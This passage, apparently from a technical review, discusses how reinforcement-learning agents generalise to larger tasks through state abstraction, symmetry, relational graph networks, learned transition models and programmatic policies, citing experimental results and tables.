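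An abstraction that merges too many states loses information the agent needs. Suppose an agent sees a sign pointing left or right and must then walk that way to a goal. Three abstract states, "left sign", "right sign" and "goal", are enough however far away the goal is. If the abstraction merged the two signs, the agent would have to guess. Even the right abstraction can't replace missing experience. If every training run shows the same sign, the agent has no way to learn what the other one means.

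Mustakim and Lehnert calculated the hot-and-cold agent's policy instead of having the agent learn it by trial and error. They listed every history that could arise in training, using grid positions hidden from the agent. They also chose the abstraction themselves and left the problem of learning one to later work.

### Symmetry

Some situations are the same apart from a rotation or reflection. An equivariant policy satisfies

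π(g·s) = g·π(s),

where g is a transformation such as a quarter turn. If the agent goes north when the goal is to the north, it must then go east when the goal is to the east, even if training never included that case. *SWAP* (2026), which applies the idea to robot parkour, explains why this restriction costs nothing in a perfectly symmetric environment: the mirror image of the best action is always a best action in the mirrored state.

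The restriction also reduces the number of distinct situations an agent has to learn, as *Reinforcement Learning Using known Invariances* (2025) describes. With four rotations, the number falls to roughly a quarter. Mazouz, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* that symmetry lowers the number of interactions an agent needs to reach the best return, and they report faster learning in robot simulations. These results are mainly evidence about the speed of learning. Symmetry lets an agent handle rotated or reflected versions of familiar situations, but it doesn't cover changes such as stronger gravity or a heavier load.

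Real environments are rarely perfectly symmetric. Suppose a goal three squares north is easy to reach, but a wall blocks the way to a goal three squares east. If the network's only inputs are the positions of the agent and the goal, it has to give both situations the same value. If the true values are 0.9 and 0.5, it may output something like 0.7, which is wrong for both. Other states' values depend on these, so the error spreads to them.

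*Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) proves that an error of at most δ in one update can lead to value errors of up to δ/(1 − γ), or 100δ when the discount factor γ is 0.99. In the paper's grid world, the strictly equivariant agent's performance fell fastest as the number of obstacles increased.

Their own agent learns where the symmetry fails. It trains two networks to predict the next state, one equivariant and one unrestricted. Where the predictions disagree strongly, a learned switch activates an unrestricted policy. The agent did best in the grid world at every number of obstacles and stayed stable on a robot-arm task where the strictly equivariant agent became unstable. On Swimmer, a simulated robot whose symmetry is nearly exact, the strictly equivariant agent did better. When gravity, for example, breaks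 the symmetry everywhere, the switch nearly always activates the unrestricted policy, and the method has little advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Relations between objects

An agent that stacks blocks may have to handle more blocks in use than it saw in training. A relational graph network, similar to those that learned shortest paths, treats blocks as nodes and passes messages between related ones, such as a block and the one underneath. *Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies* (2026) describes how such networks work directly with the facts and objects in a planning problem. Because the network processes every relation of the same kind in the same way, it can accept any number of objects.

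In *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies*, Müller, Oster and colleagues (2026) trained graph networks to imitate a planner on small problems and then tested them on larger ones. They increased the number of objects until the success rate fell below 30% or they reached 100 objects. The table gives the largest size each policy reached. All three columns use the same type of graph network and the same plans.

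| Task | Largest in training | Values of states | Values of actions | Values of actions, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 16 | 52 | 5 | 54 |
| Painting floor tiles | 18 | 8 | 8 | 60 |
| Ferrying cars | 25 | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| Delivering parcels | 40 | 47 | 50 | 100 |

The policy in the fourth column estimates the remaining cost of each action, but its training data contained only the planner's choices. It learned those costs well and gave the other actions almost the same cost, so it often chose at random. The penalty in the last column corrects this by adding

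max(0, B − Q(s, a))

to the training loss for each action a that the planner didn't choose. Q is the estimated cost, and B is the cost of the best plan plus 1. If the best plan takes six steps, for example, the penalty applies to any other action with an estimate below 7. With blocks, this one change to the objective raised the limit from 5 to 54, without any change to the type of network.

Reinforcement learning can train such policies too. *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) found that policies trained this way generalised almost as well as those from an exhaustive search over combinations of features. It traces the remaining failures to relations that graph networks can't represent and to tasks where the most efficient policy isn't general. However, *Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies* notes that greater expressive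 power doesn't always improve results.

*Equilibrium Policy Generalization* (2025) tested a policy for pursuers chasing an evader through graphs of eight real places. Without further training, the policy's average success rate fell only from 81% to 77% on graphs three to six times as large. The two rates are harder to compare, though, because pursuers on the larger graphs could catch the evader from two steps away instead of one, partly to correct for a finer grid.

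### Planning with a learned model

Moving a block has the same effect however many other blocks are on the table, so a model of such effects might generalize to larger problems even when a policy doesn't. In *On Sample-Efficient Generalized Planning via Learned Transition Models*, Gupta, Pallagani and colleagues (2026) tested this on four planning tasks. They trained models on small problems to predict the next state on the way to a goal, then tested them on larger ones. In the block-stacking task, for example, the training problems had 4 to 7 blocks and the larger test problems had 9 to 17.

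They described each state in two ways. One reserved a fixed place in the input for each object. The other counted how often each pattern of relations occurred, which gives a list of the same length for any number of objects. The table shows the best success rates on the larger problems, along with those of a transformer designed to ignore the order of objects.

| Task | Fixed places | Counts of relations | Transformer |
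|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 0% | 50% | 13% |
| Visiting every location | 16% | 100% | 64% |
| Carrying balls between rooms | 0% | 42% | 79% |
| Delivering parcels | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The relational description clearly mattered. When each block has a fixed place in the input, the place for a tenth block is empty throughout training, much like the last digit in Marcus's copying network. The parcel task may also be inherently harder, since a conventional planner given the true rules solved only 26% of the larger problems within a minute.

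The results are weaker evidence that a learned model of the world extrapolates. The model receives the current state and the goal but no action, so it predicts the next state in a good plan, which makes it more like a policy than a simulator. A program then uses the true rules to list every legal next state and picks the one closest to the prediction, so every step is valid however bad the prediction is. In the first two tasks, the best predictor was a set of decision trees, not a neural network.

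A robot that also had to learn the rules could plan a route that seems to work only because of an error in its model. Overestimated values pose the same danger in offline learning.

### Policies written as programs

A short program can state a rule that holds at any scale, such as "keep the wall on your right until you find the exit". Several studies reported that policies written as programs generalised far better than neural networks. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2025) repeated three of the comparisons with more carefully trained networks.

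In a car-racing game, the original networks drove fast on their training track and crashed on new ones, while the programs drove more slowly and finished. When Rajabpour and colleagues halved the reward for speed, only 13 of 30 networks learned to complete the easier training track, but 76% of those also completed one new track and 69% completed another. On a harder training track, only four of 15 networks learned to finish a lap, and all four completed both of its test tracks. The original networks had failed largely because they drove too fast for the new bends.

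In the Karel tasks, an agent moves around a small grid and then a grid of 100 × 100 squares. The programs received information only about the squares next to the agent, while one of the original networks received the whole grid. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network the same limited information as the programs, plus the network's own last action.

| Task on the large grid | Program | Network with full view | Network with limited view |
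|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing stairs | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Escaping a maze | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Topping off markers | 0.21 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Visiting four corners | 0.45 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Harvesting | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

The limited view works like a state abstraction. The squares around the agent look much the same on a large grid as on a small one, so the network receives few new inputs. In these tasks, the choice of input explains the original gap better than the difference between programs and networks.

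The third comparison, on getting a car out of a tight parking space, was less clear. When the space became tighter than in training, the average success rate fell from 26% to 16% for programs and from 86% to 18% for networks. But two of the 30 programs solved all 100 test cases, and no network did.

Rajabpour and colleagues then designed a maze with few walls, where following a wall doesn't help and the agent needs an organised memory of the places it has visited. A language model wrote and revised Python programs for a 20 × 20 version. After 21 rounds it produced breadth-first search, a standard algorithm that explores places in order of their distance from the start and works in a maze of any size. A network with memory scored about 0.1 out of 1 on both the small and the 100 × 100 mazes. Because the network never learned the small maze, its score on the large one is weak evidence about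 extrapolation. The program also needs to jump between distant places as it searches, which a robot in a real maze can't do.

### Who supplies the structure

The main objection to all these designs is that someone has to know the right structure in advance. A robot's designer may know that its body is symmetric, but not which features of an unfamiliar kitchen will matter. Several of the methods learn part of their structure, so it helps to separate the parts people supplied from the parts learned in training.

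| Design | Supplied by people | Found by training or search |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic head | Addition and a quadratic term | Which quantities to combine |
| State abstraction | Which histories to merge | The best action for each group |
| Symmetric policy with a switch | The possible rotations or reflections | Where the symmetry holds |
| Graph policy | The objects and their relations | How to use them |
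| Gupta and colleagues' planner | Objects, relations and the rules of action | Which state to aim for next |
| Program from a language model | A scoring function and instructions | The algorithm |

In most rows, training chooses within a range that a person has defined. Chang and colleagues' agent can learn that quarter-turn symmetry fails near a wall, but it can't discover a symmetry that nobody listed. Graph policies don't have to identify objects and relations, because planning tasks come with a list of them. A robot with a camera has to identify them itself, and may do so badly in unfamiliar conditions.

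Zhang and colleagues also tried to learn structure by fitting equations to an agent's experience and using them to guide its policy. They tested this on a simulated weight that the agent had to bring to rest. When the weight started five times further away than in training, the return was −10,000, compared with −105,000 without the equations. At 50 times the distance, both versions did worse than a baseline with neither equations nor an arithmetic head. The fitted equations had left out the agent's own actions, a mistake that Zhang and colleagues later corrected in the code, so the experiment is only a rough guide to what the method can do. People had also chosen in advance which terms the equations could contain.

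The breadth-first search program is the best counterexample to the objection. The language model introduced a queue, which the networks lacked and nobody had built into the policy. But breadth-first search is in many textbooks, and the model had almost certainly learned it from its training data. The model matched a known algorithm to a new problem, which is useful but easier than discovering a new algorithm.

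### Whether scale and data can do the same job

People who favour broad training can reply that a large enough network will learn these structures from varied data. Symmetry is often cheap to teach this way. An engineer can rotate each recorded experience by a quarter, a half and three quarters of a turn, which gives four times as much data and needs no special architecture. Interchangeable objects are more expensive. Ten blocks can appear in the input in

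10! = 3,628,800

different orders. A network may learn from a small sample that the order doesn't matter, but a graph network gets this right from the start.

Ordinary networks sometimes learn to treat new objects like familiar ones. *How Neural Networks Generalize* summarises an experiment by Felix Hill and colleagues in which an agent used a standard network with no special relational structure. After learning to lift some objects, the agent lifted new ones more than 91% of the time. When it had to put new objects somewhere, it succeeded about 50% of the time.

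Gupta and colleagues' models had one to two million parameters and beat much larger transformers on two of the four tasks. This shows that structure can matter more than size when data are scarce. But the case for scale depends on broad data as well as large networks, so this isn't a fair test of it. The training set for stacking blocks contained nine problems, and one of the transformers hadn't trained on any of the other three tasks.

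Mustakim and Lehnert suggest that agents may need tight limits on their resources to generalise to larger tasks, and contrast this with making models bigger. Their results support limiting how many situations an agent treats as different, which isn't the same as limiting its number of weights. Even a very large network could respond identically to thousands of histories, and a small one could respond differently because of irrelevant details.

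Scale can also supply the structure indirectly, when a large model writes a small program to control the agent. The model's broad training helps it find the algorithm, and the program applies that algorithm to problems of any size. *EliteTable* (2026) applies this approach to standard control tasks by revising policies' source code instead of a network's weights. It reports improvements but no matched comparison with neural training, and doesn't establish that the programs are robust to new conditions. Such a program also needs meaningful inputs, such as the angle of a pole or the position of a wall. If a robot has only a camera, a neural network still has to produce those numbers, and the program will act on them even when they are wrong.
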